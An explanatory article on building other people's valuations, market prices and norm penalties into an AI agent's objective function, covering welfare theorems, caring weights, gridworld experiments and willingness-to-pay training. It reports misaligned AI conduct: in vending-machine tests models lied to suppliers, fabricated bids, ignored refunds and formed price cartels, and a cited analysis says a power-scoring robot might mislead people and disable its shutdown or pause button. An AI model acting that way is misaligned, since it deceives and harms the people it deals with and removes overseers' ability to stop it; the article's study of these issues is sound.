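# Encoding social norms and market prices in an artificial agent's objective function

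## The problem and the parts of the proposed objective

An objective function, or utility function, scores outcomes for an artificial agent, which is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. The agent estimates the likely results of each available action and takes the one with the best expected score. Designers usually write the function for a particular task and leave out the harm the agent does to other people. One proposed solution is to add other people's gains and losses to the score, using market prices to estimate them. Because much of what people care about has no price or a misleading one, the proposal also lowers the score when the agent breaks a social norm. The idea draws on welfare economics, moral philosophy and machine learning.

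Suppose a delivery agent can earn its owner an extra $100 by taking a loud route through a residential street at night. Each of the thirty people who live along the route would pay $5 to avoid the noise. An agent whose score counts only the owner's earnings takes the loud route, and it would still do so if each resident would pay $5,000.

### Why an agent ignores what its objective omits

If two outcomes differ only in something the function does not measure, they get the same score, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the unmeasured thing uses resources that could raise the score, the agent has a reason to take them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a machine far more capable than any human whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, because nothing in its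 goal counts against doing so.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem along these lines in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. Such an objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about. More of any attribute is better for the person, but all of them draw on limited resources. If an omitted attribute is above its lowest possible level, the agent can lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and raise its score. The agent therefore settles only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

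Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommendation system. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best feasible mix sets each at 5, for a total of 20. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement quality pushes those two to about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for the others, for a total of about 14. When the ranking started with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rose for a while, levelled off and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy included. In their analysis, the loss becomes arbitrarily large only if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and gains in the others cannot keep making up for the decline.

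The obvious response is to add the missing attributes to the objective, but this leaves open how accurate the new entries have to be. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives that score every state of the world but get some scores wrong. One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. An agent whose objective matches people's values on the other three settings but scores the collision at 1.0 will choose the collision.

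In Cross and colleagues' finite model, if people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong score is enough to make a catastrophic objective possible. The result shows that such an objective could pass a test of the agent's values, but not how often this would happen. The test can be looser if people regard many states as perfect. Cross and colleagues take the result as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimises, for instance by having it pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best. The problem applies directly to an objective that relies on estimated valuations, because the estimates will contain errors.

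Nobody writes down everything a language model pursues. Developers train the model on a reward function, a signal that scores its behaviour during training, but the trained model may end up pursuing something else. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test that gives a model $500, a simulated vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the most, $15,515 on average, and never lied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding with rivals about thirty times and decided against it, but it did lie to suppliers. It once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. So even when their goal mentions only money, these models hold back from some ways of making it. But what they refrain from differs from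 model to model, so a designer who wants a particular harm avoided cannot rely on this restraint.

### Valuations, prices and externalities

A person's valuation of an outcome is how much that person thinks they gain or lose from it, expressed as a number, most commonly an amount of money. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get or avoid something. For each resident on the loud route, it is $5. A price is the amount a good sells for. Two buyers may pay the same price for something that one values far more than the other does, and something that nobody trades has no price.

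Prices still carry a good deal of information. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that they reflect scarcity and combine the decisions of all buyers and sellers, including moral ones. If enough shoppers want eggs from humanely kept hens, farmers will supply them. But shoppers can respond only to what they know, and sellers can often hide how they make a product. Some losses also have no market price. A job provides company, status and a sense of purpose as well as a wage, and a worker who loses it cannot buy these separately, so the lost wage understates the harm.

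The noise on the delivery route is an externality, a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction who isn't compensated for the cost or charged for the benefit. Pollution and congestion are the standard examples. Externalities can also be good, as when one person's invention gives other people ideas. Economists use a separate term, "pecuniary externality", for a gain or loss that reaches others only through changed prices. If the delivery agent works so cheaply that a rival courier loses customers, the rival's loss is a pecuniary externality. So is the fall in wages when machines replace workers.

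### When prices would be enough

Under strict conditions, the agent would not need any concern for others. This follows from the first welfare theorem, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu established in the 1950s. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that voluntary trade in complete and perfectly competitive markets leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Markets are complete when people can make every possible trade, including trades in future goods and in effects on third parties, so every external effect has a price. Perfect competition requires that nobody has market power, that trading costs nothing and that everyone has the same information.

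In such an economy, people could buy and sell quiet in the street. If the residents had the right to quiet, the agent's owner would have to pay them at least $150 to make noise that night, and would not do that to earn $100. If the owner had the right to make noise, the residents could offer between $100 and $150 for a quiet night, and the owner would accept. In both cases, an agent that only maximized profit would take the quiet route.

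The residents are richer in one case than in the other, however, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. The efficient outcome a market reaches depends on who starts with what. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the market as maximising a weighted total of everyone's welfare, in which each person's weight depends on their initial endowment, so people who start with little get little weight. Under the second welfare theorem, society can use the same perfect markets to reach whatever final distribution it chooses, provided it first reallocates the endowments. An agent that infers other people's valuations from market prices therefore also weights those people according to the existing distribution of wealth, whether or not its designer meant it to.

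Korinek also notes that the theorem concerns the allocation of existing resources and does not guarantee that markets will steer innovation towards the technologies that are best for society.

### Norms, conscientiousness and cooperation

Streets have no market for quiet, and people often rely on norms where prices fail. A social norm is a rule of behaviour, such as waiting one's turn in a queue, that people in a group expect each other to follow and often enforce by disapproval. A sanction is any penalty that others impose on someone who breaks the rule. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) mention employees, customers and shareholders who press a company to give up a practice they consider unethical. Such pressure affects a company only through the people in it, which is one reason Korinek and Balwit think informal norms are not enough without laws.

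A designer who wants an agent to keep a norm can subtract from its score for each breach, but a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh this norm penalty. The alternative is a side constraint, which rules out the action whatever the gain. The choice relates to a general limit of objective functions. Korinek and Balwit note that no utility function can capture lexicographic preferences, such as those of someone who would not accept the smallest loss of safety for any amount of money.

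Conscientious behaviour means avoiding harm to others and obeying norms even when nobody is checking and no penalty follows. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did not behave this way in a vending-machine test. It set a record for earnings while it fabricated supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The customers were simulated, so the result does not establish what the model would do in a live business.

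Cooperative behaviour means acting so that all parties do better than if each pursued only its own payoff. An agent can cooperate in this sense without being conscientious, depending on who counts as a party. The members of a price cartel, for example, cooperate with each other to make their customers pay more. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined such a cartel in all six of the games in which it competed with other sellers.

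### Whose goals the agent serves

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two senses in which an AI system can be aligned. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of externalities. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he learns of the polarisation and changes nothing, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment. Likewise, the delivery agent on the loud route is directly aligned with an owner who cares only about money.

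Better engineering can help an operator like Mark, who is dismayed by the harm, but it does nothing about operators who do not mind it. To deal with those operators, Korinek and Balwit look to norms, laws and taxes. They also want society to impose norms directly on AI systems, not only on the people who run them, as these systems take over more decisions.

Social alignment requires an agent to count the harm it causes, but not to avoid all harm. A system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may still be worth running. How to add up the gains and losses is a choice. A social welfare function scores outcomes for society as a whole. The utilitarian version sums everyone's utility with equal weight, while the Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the worst-off person's utility.

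Both presuppose that society has a complete ranking of outcomes. Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method can produce one from individuals' rankings unless a single person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit use only a partial ordering, made up of the comparisons on which people generally agree, and they count a system as socially aligned if its choices never contradict these. An objective function requires more, because its designer has to score even the outcomes about which people disagree.

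### The objective in symbols

The proposal as a whole fits in one line:

U = G + Σ wᵢvᵢ − λN

U is the score whose expected value the agent tries to maximize. G is the value of its own task, which for the delivery agent is the owner's earnings. vᵢ is the estimated gain or loss to person i, with losses negative, and the agent multiplies it by the weight wᵢ, which some papers call a "caring coefficient". The sum covers everyone affected except the owner, whose interest is already in G. N measures how far an action violates norms, and λ (lambda) converts N into the units of the other terms, so λN is the norm penalty.

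If every weight and λ are zero, only G remains, and the agent considers only its task. If every weight is 1 and all amounts are in dollars, G plus the sum is the total monetary gain to everyone. Maximising that total means maximising economic efficiency, regardless of how the gains are distributed.

The delivery agent's quiet route is the baseline and scores zero. On the loud route, G is 100 and vᵢ is −5 for each of the thirty residents, for a total of −150. If the noise breaks no norm, so that N is zero, and every resident has the same weight w, the loud route scores 100 − 150w. It beats the quiet route by 100 when w is 0 and loses by 50 when w is 1. The routes tie when w is 2/3, and the agent takes the quiet one at any higher weight.

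## Weights on other people's valuations

The weighted sum Σ wᵢvᵢ is the simplest way to make an agent count other people's gains and losses. Edgeworth used the idea in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he imagined two bargainers who each maximise their own utility plus a fraction of the other's. He called this fraction a coefficient of "effective sympathy". Selfish bargainers can settle on any deal that leaves no way to help one of them without hurting the other, and there are usually many such deals. As the coefficients grow, the range of possible deals narrows. When both coefficients reach 1, both bargainers want to maximise their total utility, so they settle on the deal that does.

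A blog post, *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, extends the sum to everyone. Each person has a row of weights on people's valuations, with a weight of 1 on their own. A mother might give 1/2 to her partner and to each of her children, and 1/10,000 to every stranger. She would then care just enough about strangers to die to save 10,000 of them.

The post also shows that universal approval does not prove a plan is good. Two parents consider a toy that would bring 10 units of enjoyment to their child and a loss of 9 to each of them. If each parent gives the child a weight of 1 and the other parent a weight of 0, each scores the purchase at −9 + 10 = 1. The child wants the toy too, so all three approve, although the total falls by 8. This happens because the child's gain is counted three times and each parent's loss only once.

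### Rewards that count other people

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, brought the weighted sum into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In most of their models, the agent works alone until its task is finished, and other people then have to make do with what it leaves behind. With w for the weights, the agent receives w₁r₁ at every step, and at the last step it also receives

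γw₂ Σ P(V)V(s′)

Here r₁ is the reward for the agent's own task and s′ is the state in which it finishes. V(s′) is the total reward that someone else can expect to collect from that state onwards. The agent doesn't know the true V, so it gives each of several candidates a probability P(V), which makes the sum an expected value. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces later rewards.

A rare disaster can be hard to see in an average, so Alamdari and colleagues tried a worst-case version. It uses the lowest V(s′) among all candidates with a probability above zero, which means a one-in-a-million candidate counts as much as a nearly certain one.

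Both versions also reward the agent for doing people favours. To make it only avoid harm, the researchers replaced V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the state in which the agent started. The agent then loses reward for making things worse than this baseline but gains none for improving on it. It can still do some damage and then just enough good to cancel it.

Other versions give each person a separate weight, or count only the person with the lowest weighted expected reward, similar to the Rawlsian welfare function. In the worst-off version, raising someone's weight makes them more likely to be the person counted if their expected reward is negative, but less likely if it is positive.

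Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, presented the same reward functions as a way to serve people whose values differ. They suggested giving larger weights to people with lower expected reward and using voting to settle what a group values. Their example is a robot that cooks in a student kitchen and should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens apart. They regard such norms as useful for serving other people's welfare but, unlike the proposal with a separate norm penalty, do not require the agent to follow norms for their own sake.

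### What the weights did in gridworlds

The 2021 experiments took place in gridworlds, which are small simulated maps made of squares. In one of them, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that opened with a single shared key. An agent lost 1 point of reward for every step, and 100 if it never got the key. The second agent followed a fixed routine, while the first learned with different weights on the second agent's reward.

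| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent did | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Let the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent lost 1 by returning the key and saved the second 90, so returning it was worthwhile at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. The first agent lost 8 by waiting and saved the second 8, so waiting required a weight above 1 and added nothing to the total. The delivery agent's threshold of 2/3 is the same kind of ratio, $100 gained divided by $150 lost. When an agent can avoid a large harm at little loss to itself, even a very small weight is enough to make it do so, and the exact weight hardly matters.

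In another version, too much weight caused waste. The agents took turns, and the first could also carry wood and a hammer to the factory for the second. Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent 700 times, with weights from 0 to 7. At high weights, it carried the wood and hammer even though the second agent could have fetched them at the same cost or less. The combined reward was highest at a weight in between.

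A third map had a garden on the shortest path to the exit. Its owner, Alice, lost 20 whenever someone walked through it. With no weight on Alice, the agent took the shortest path, and with a weight of 1 it went around. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 to build a fence, which also forced a third person, Bob, to take the long way. The agent counted the loss of 20 that the fence spared Alice as 200.

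The choice of formula also affected what the agent did. On a map where several other agents would later want to play with a doll, the expected-value agent moved it closer to most of them, and the worst-case agent minimised the distance for whoever was furthest away. The harm-only agent left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one of the others worse off.

These worlds were tiny and deterministic. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to work out how an agent could get realistic values for the people around it.

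### An incentive never to finish

Because other people's rewards enter only at the last step, an agent that expects them to be negative can put off the penalty by not finishing. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and γ is 0.9. Walking in circles forever gives it a return of −1/(1 − 0.9), or −10. If finishing now would leave others with an expected loss of 30 and their weight is 1, the agent's return from finishing is −1 − 0.9 × 30, or −28, so it keeps walking.

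Alamdari and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if γ is 1, every step carries a penalty for the agent, and the agent can always reach an end state, because waiting forever then incurs an infinite penalty. The proof does not apply when the agent discounts the future or can wait without a penalty, and the 2024 paper still lists the problem as a complication.

### Penalising inequality

A linear sum is indifferent to who gets what, apart from the weights. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a non-linear alternative in 1999 to explain why people in experiments turn down unfair offers and share money with strangers. Person 1, in a group of n people with payoffs x, has the utility

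U₁ = x₁ − α/(n−1) Σ max(xⱼ − x₁, 0) − β/(n−1) Σ max(x₁ − xⱼ, 0)

The α term represents the pain of having less than others, and the β term represents the discomfort of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1 and no larger than α.

With two people, the formula reduces to (1 − β)x₁ + βx₂ when person 1 is ahead, and to (1 + α)x₁ − αx₂ when person 1 is behind. The weights change with rank, and the weight on anyone better off is negative, so an agent built this way would pay to make a richer person poorer. That may describe people well, but a designer would probably set α to zero.

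The formula also averages over the others instead of adding them up. If everyone on the delivery route starts out equal, the loud route puts the owner $105 ahead of each resident and scores 100 − 105β, so the agent takes it unless β is above about 0.95. Three hundred residents would give the same score as thirty, whereas in a linear sum they would count ten times as much.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the negative weights by having the agent pass each person's value through a function f that rises more and more slowly, and then average the results. Helping someone badly off raises the score more than helping someone well off, but a gain to anybody still raises it. He considered counting only the worst-off person and rejected it, partly because one inconsolable person would then determine everything the agent does.

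### When people care about each other

So far, the weights have multiplied how well each person's own life goes. But people also care about each other, and a designer might want to count that too. Each person's utility then depends on everyone else's. For two people with their own enjoyments u₁ and u₂:

U₁ = u₁ + aU₂ and U₂ = u₂ + bU₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = (u₁ + au₂)/(1 − ab). A commenter in the forum thread *Taking into account another's preferences* compares this to reflections in a pair of mirrors, because I am happy that you are happy that I am happy. If a and b are both 0.5, the feedback multiplies the result by 1.33, and if both are 0.9, by 5.3. If both are 1, there is generally no solution. If both are above 1, the denominator is negative, and the formula gives both people a lower score when both enjoy life more.

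For a larger group, the weights form a matrix A and the equations become U = u + AU. The solution is U = (I − A)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse contains the effective weights, including indirect ones. If Ann cares about Ben and Ben cares about Cara, for example, Ann has an indirect weight on Cara. With non-negative weights, the feedback converges only if every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in absolute value, which is true whenever each person's weights on others add up to less than 1. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, worked out when such a system determines a unique set of preferences over who gets what.

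If each of the thirty residents gives a weight of just 0.1 to the total utility of each neighbour, each resident's weights add up to 2.9 and the utilities grow without bound. In a street of that size, the weight has to stay below 1/29, or about 0.034.

Counting only personal welfare removes the feedback, but the estimates may include concern for others. If each resident would pay $5 for their own quiet and another 50 cents for each neighbour's, the residents together would pay $585 instead of $150, and the agent would take the quiet route at a much lower weight on their valuations.

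### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing scale

The best-known argument for adding utilities, rather than combining them some other way, is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. In the conditions given by Mongin (1994), each person has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which means that they choose among gambles by expected utility. So does a moral observer, whose place the agent takes here. The Pareto condition requires the observer to be indifferent between two gambles if everyone else is, and its stronger form also requires the observer to prefer whatever everyone prefers. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

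If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer's score can depend only on individual expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two gambles averages each person's expected utility, and it must average the observer's score too. Because the score always preserves averages in this way, it is a linear function of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant.

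*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to CEV, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more. The post assumes only that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, and derives from this that the AI must be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Suppose the AI favoured B over A although everyone was indifferent. Adding a tiny chance of something better to A would make everyone prefer A, but the AI would still favour B, which contradicts the assumption.

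The theorem is a problem for Hibbard's function f. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people a utility of 1 and the other 0, while the alternative gives both 0.45 for certain. Each person prefers the toss, because its expected utility is 0.5. If f is the square root, the toss scores 1 in total and the certain option about 1.34, so the agent chooses the certain option against both people's preferences. An agent that counts only the worst-off person makes the same choice. Someone who cares about equality in the final result will accept this choice and reject Harsanyi's Pareto condition for gambles.

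The theorem does not provide an objective function, even for those who accept all its conditions, because it leaves open both the weights and the scale of each person's utilities. Doubling all of someone's utilities changes none of their choices, and halving their weight cancels the effect, so a weight has no meaning until someone fixes the units. If the agent recorded one resident's losses in cents and the others' in dollars, that resident would count a hundred times as much. Mongin proved a version that covers all possible sets of individual utilities at once. A symmetry condition can then make the weights equal, but equal weights are fair only if people's utilities were already comparable.

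The economist Amartya Sen doubted that Harsanyi's theorem is about utilitarianism, calling it "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015). A von Neumann–Morgenstern function describes how someone chooses among gambles, but does not necessarily measure how well off they are. For example, a cautious person with well-being b might choose as if maximising the square root of b. Harsanyi's sum would then add up the square roots, while a utilitarian would add up the b's.

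Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that Sen's criticism of Harsanyi treats utilities as ordinal, so only their ranking is meaningful, whereas utilitarianism needs the sizes of the differences between them. John Broome and Mathias Risse replied that expected utility theory contains more than a ranking. Weymark grants that he and Sen had overlooked this, but doesn't think it gives Harsanyi the normative support he needs.

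Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, answers Sen differently, arguing that "well-being" never had a precise numerical meaning that the utilities could fail to match, so Harsanyi did as much as anyone could coherently ask. Fleurbaey and Mongin instead start from a separate utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must follow a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Their result makes the theorem more relevant to ethics, but a designer still has to choose the weights.

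In practice, the designer picks a scale. Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as a unit, equal for everyone. He defended this as a practical rule that would not survive every philosophical objection. Hibbard has people rate possible futures from 0 to 1, which he likens to "one person, one vote". He admits that adding such ratings has no rigorous basis, but sees no other way to avoid making one person a dictator. His scale gives the same range to someone with mild preferences as to someone facing torture, and people can gain influence by exaggerating. Willingness to pay measures valuations in money, but it favours the rich, as market prices do.

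### Who gets a weight

Leaving someone out of the sum is the same as giving them a weight of zero. Alamdari and colleagues would allow weights on rivers and the climate as well as on people, and they warn that someone could choose negative weights to build a deliberately harmful agent. Nobody chooses such weights by hand for a language model, but researchers have tried to measure the ones it acts on.

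Hibbard's agent averages over the people alive when it makes its decision, because otherwise it could raise its score by creating humans who are easy to please. It counts a person it expects to die as a zero, because if it dropped them from the average, it could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

Neither treatment works if the agent counts only the worst-off person. Assigning zero to someone who is going to die would fix the minimum at zero whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to help anyone else. Dropping the person would again give the agent a reason to let them die. Hibbard suggests that the current members decide by consensus which new kinds of beings to admit, but the designer would still have to choose the first members.

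### Scoring people's power instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do not use people's valuations. Their robot considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, without trying to find out which ones the person wants. It estimates the probability that the person could reach each goal, given what they know, the mistakes they make and how others behave. It then adds up the squares of these probabilities to get a number X for each person. Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has an X of 8, which Heitzig and Potham express as 3 bits of power, because 2³ = 8.

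Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Two goals that are certain to be achieved give an X of 2, while four goals with a probability of one half each give only 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, the measure also avoids "utility monsters", hypothetical beings who gain so much from everything that a sum of utilities would give them all the resources.

The robot adds up 1/X for everyone and tries to keep the total small. If one of two people falls from two options to one, their 1/X rises from 0.5 to 1. If the other person already has at least two options, giving them more power lowers the total by less than 0.5, however much they gain. The robot therefore never leaves one person with a single option to give more to someone who already has at least two.

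Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a human and the square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

The approach ignores how much people value each goal. It counts every goal on the list equally, so losing a night's sleep matters no more than losing the ability to do something nobody wants to do. The result also depends on how the designer divides the possible futures into goals, much as a weighted sum depends on its units.

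Some of the robot's incentives are also worrying. According to Heitzig and Potham's analysis, it might mislead people about how others will behave if that helps them reach more goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, since a destroyed robot cannot help anyone. It might also disable its pause button if it considered itself useful enough.

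## Estimating valuations from market prices

An objective that adds up other people's gains and losses needs a number for each vᵢ. Market prices are the obvious source because they are plentiful and public. But a price is only the value of one more unit to the marginal buyer, who is barely willing to pay it. Most buyers would have paid more, so the price is a poor measure of what the whole supply is worth to them.

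### Marginal value and total value

Suppose a village well yields five barrels of water a day. The villagers would pay $40 for the first barrel, which they drink, $20 for the second, $10 for the third, $5 for the fourth and $2 for the fifth, which they use to water flowers. Economists call such a list a demand schedule. The fifth barrel stays unsold at any price above $2, so in a competitive market the price settles at about $2. The day's water then sells for $10, although the villagers value it at $77.

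Now suppose an agent's task would spoil some of the water. If the villagers give up the least valuable uses first, the losses are as follows.

| Barrels spoiled | Loss at the market price | Loss to the villagers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $2 |
| 2 | $4 | $7 |
| 3 | $6 | $17 |
| 4 | $8 | $37 |
| 5 | $10 | $77 |

The price is exactly right for one barrel. If a task earns $30 but spoils all five barrels, an agent that relies on the price expects a net gain of $20, while the true result is a net loss of $47. For a large increase in supply, the price overstates the value of the added barrels, because each extra barrel is worth less than the one before.

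A price only puts a bound on any particular person's valuation. Someone who buys a barrel at $2 values it at $2 or more, while someone who doesn't buy one either values it at less or cannot afford it. To reconstruct the rest of the schedule, the agent would need data on how much people bought at other prices.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning and explained why prices carry so much information. He wrote that the facts a planner would need never exist in one place. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Statistics can't convey this knowledge because they combine things that differ in location and quality.

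Prices get around this problem. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. People who use tin then use less of it, and demand grows for its substitutes and for the substitutes of those substitutes. Hardly any of the people who adjust need to know why the price rose.

Hayek added that even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices. To avoid recalculating the entire economy for every small adjustment, it would give each resource a number for its importance relative to everything else and consult only those numbers. He made this claim only about small changes, and the example of the well shows why that limit matters.

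Hayek's argument supports relying on prices for ordinary inputs such as fuel and warehouse space. The delivery agent doesn't have to find out who else wants the fuel it burns, as long as neither it nor other automated traders have distorted the price. But the argument also counts against part of the proposal, because Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot and thought no central authority could collect what they know. An agent that estimates everybody's valuations and adds them up is attempting something close to what he thought impossible. His alternative requires a market, though, and there is no market for quiet.

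### Valuing things that nobody sells

Economists often infer the value of an unpriced good from the price of something that includes it. If otherwise identical flats rent for $150 a month less on a street with nightly deliveries, the tenants of the quiet flats are paying about $5 a night for quiet. Economists can make the same comparison with house prices. The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the theory of such comparisons in 1974.

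Economists can use wages to estimate how much money people accept for taking on a risk of death. Suppose a job carries an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year and pays $1,000 a year more than similar safe work. Ten thousand people in such jobs together receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year from the extra risk. Economists call the $10 million the "value of a statistical life".

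These methods need data on everything else that differs between the flats or the jobs, and they capture only the harms that tenants and workers know about. They also produce marginal values. The people who mind noise least tend to move to the noisy street, and many of those who stay away would pay far more than $5 to avoid the noise.

The other approach is to ask people what they would pay, which works even for things that don't affect any market price, such as the survival of a remote wilderness. But the answers can be insensitive to quantity. In a survey from the early 1990s by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. An agent that took these answers literally would value a bird at 4 cents in the first case and less than a twentieth of a cent in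 the last.

The wording of the question also matters, because people usually demand more money to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. The appropriate question depends on who has the right to decide. If the residents have a right to quiet, the agent should use the amount they would accept as compensation for the noise.

People can also describe in words what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well this works with how well observing choices works. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices and predicted 74% of that participant's later choices. Another copy received the instructions and predicted 71%. Two past choices were as informative as the average set of instructions.

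Participants' difficulty in expressing themselves seems to explain much of this gap, because instructions an AI wrote in the same setting did about as well as the choices. About a quarter of participants did better with their own instructions, but participants were no better than chance at picking the method that suited them. The experiment is weak evidence that an agent should trust what people do over what they say, because it covered only gambles for money and the difference was small.

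### Willingness to pay as training data

Developers usually train language models on ordinal feedback, in which a person sees two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that such data lack the information needed to trade off one improvement against another. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, and another gives slightly more polished answers to two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but if correcting the error is worth 100 and each more polished answer is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

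No algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always select the best available model. For example, two models might differ on two prompts, with model A better on the first and model B better on the second. Two developers could agree about this, but one might care more about the first prompt and prefer A overall, while the other prefers B. Their comparisons would be identical no matter how many they made, so the algorithm would have to give them the same model, and one of them would get the wrong one.

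The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often ordinal training goes wrong. A developer would also reveal the missing information, without using money, by comparing whole models or choosing between lotteries that involve several prompts. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying choices between lotteries in future work.

Existing methods fill the gap with an assumption. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response 2 to response 1 is

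1/(1 + e^(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two responses. The model infers from near-unanimous choices that the difference in reward is large. But nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, just as nearly everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair, which is too few to estimate a probability.

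Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay from five labellers. For each pair of responses, the labeller stated the most they would spend to get the better one. One labeller stated 6.34 when the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 when both answers to another question were acceptable. The labellers reported that giving an amount took 6 to 10% longer than only marking the better response. Several people labelled the same small set and agreed about 67% of the time.

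If w is the amount for moving from response y to response y′ on prompt x, training looks for the reward function r that minimises

Σ [r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w]²

The difference in reward between two responses should thus match the amount. The language model then learns to maximise the average reward. Whitfill and Slocum proved that, with enough data and accurate amounts, this always selects the model the developer likes best. In their experiments, they used a shortcut that trains the language model directly on the amounts. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the ordinal method it modifies.

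On held-out judgments, the method's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than DPO's. The method had an advantage in this test because DPO had not been trained on amounts, but the result still shows that the labels contain more than noise.

A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to decide which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO. In a simulation where another AI model supplied the preferences, training on amounts led to about 50% more reward. Training Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the real judgments produced more mixed results.

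| Measure | DPO | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of response quality | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge | 56.7% | 56.4% |

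Training on amounts made the model better at the comparisons people cared about and worse at matters of style, as intended. It won about 55% more often on Arena-Hard but still lost about 94% of the time. Both methods were close to chance at picking the preferred response.

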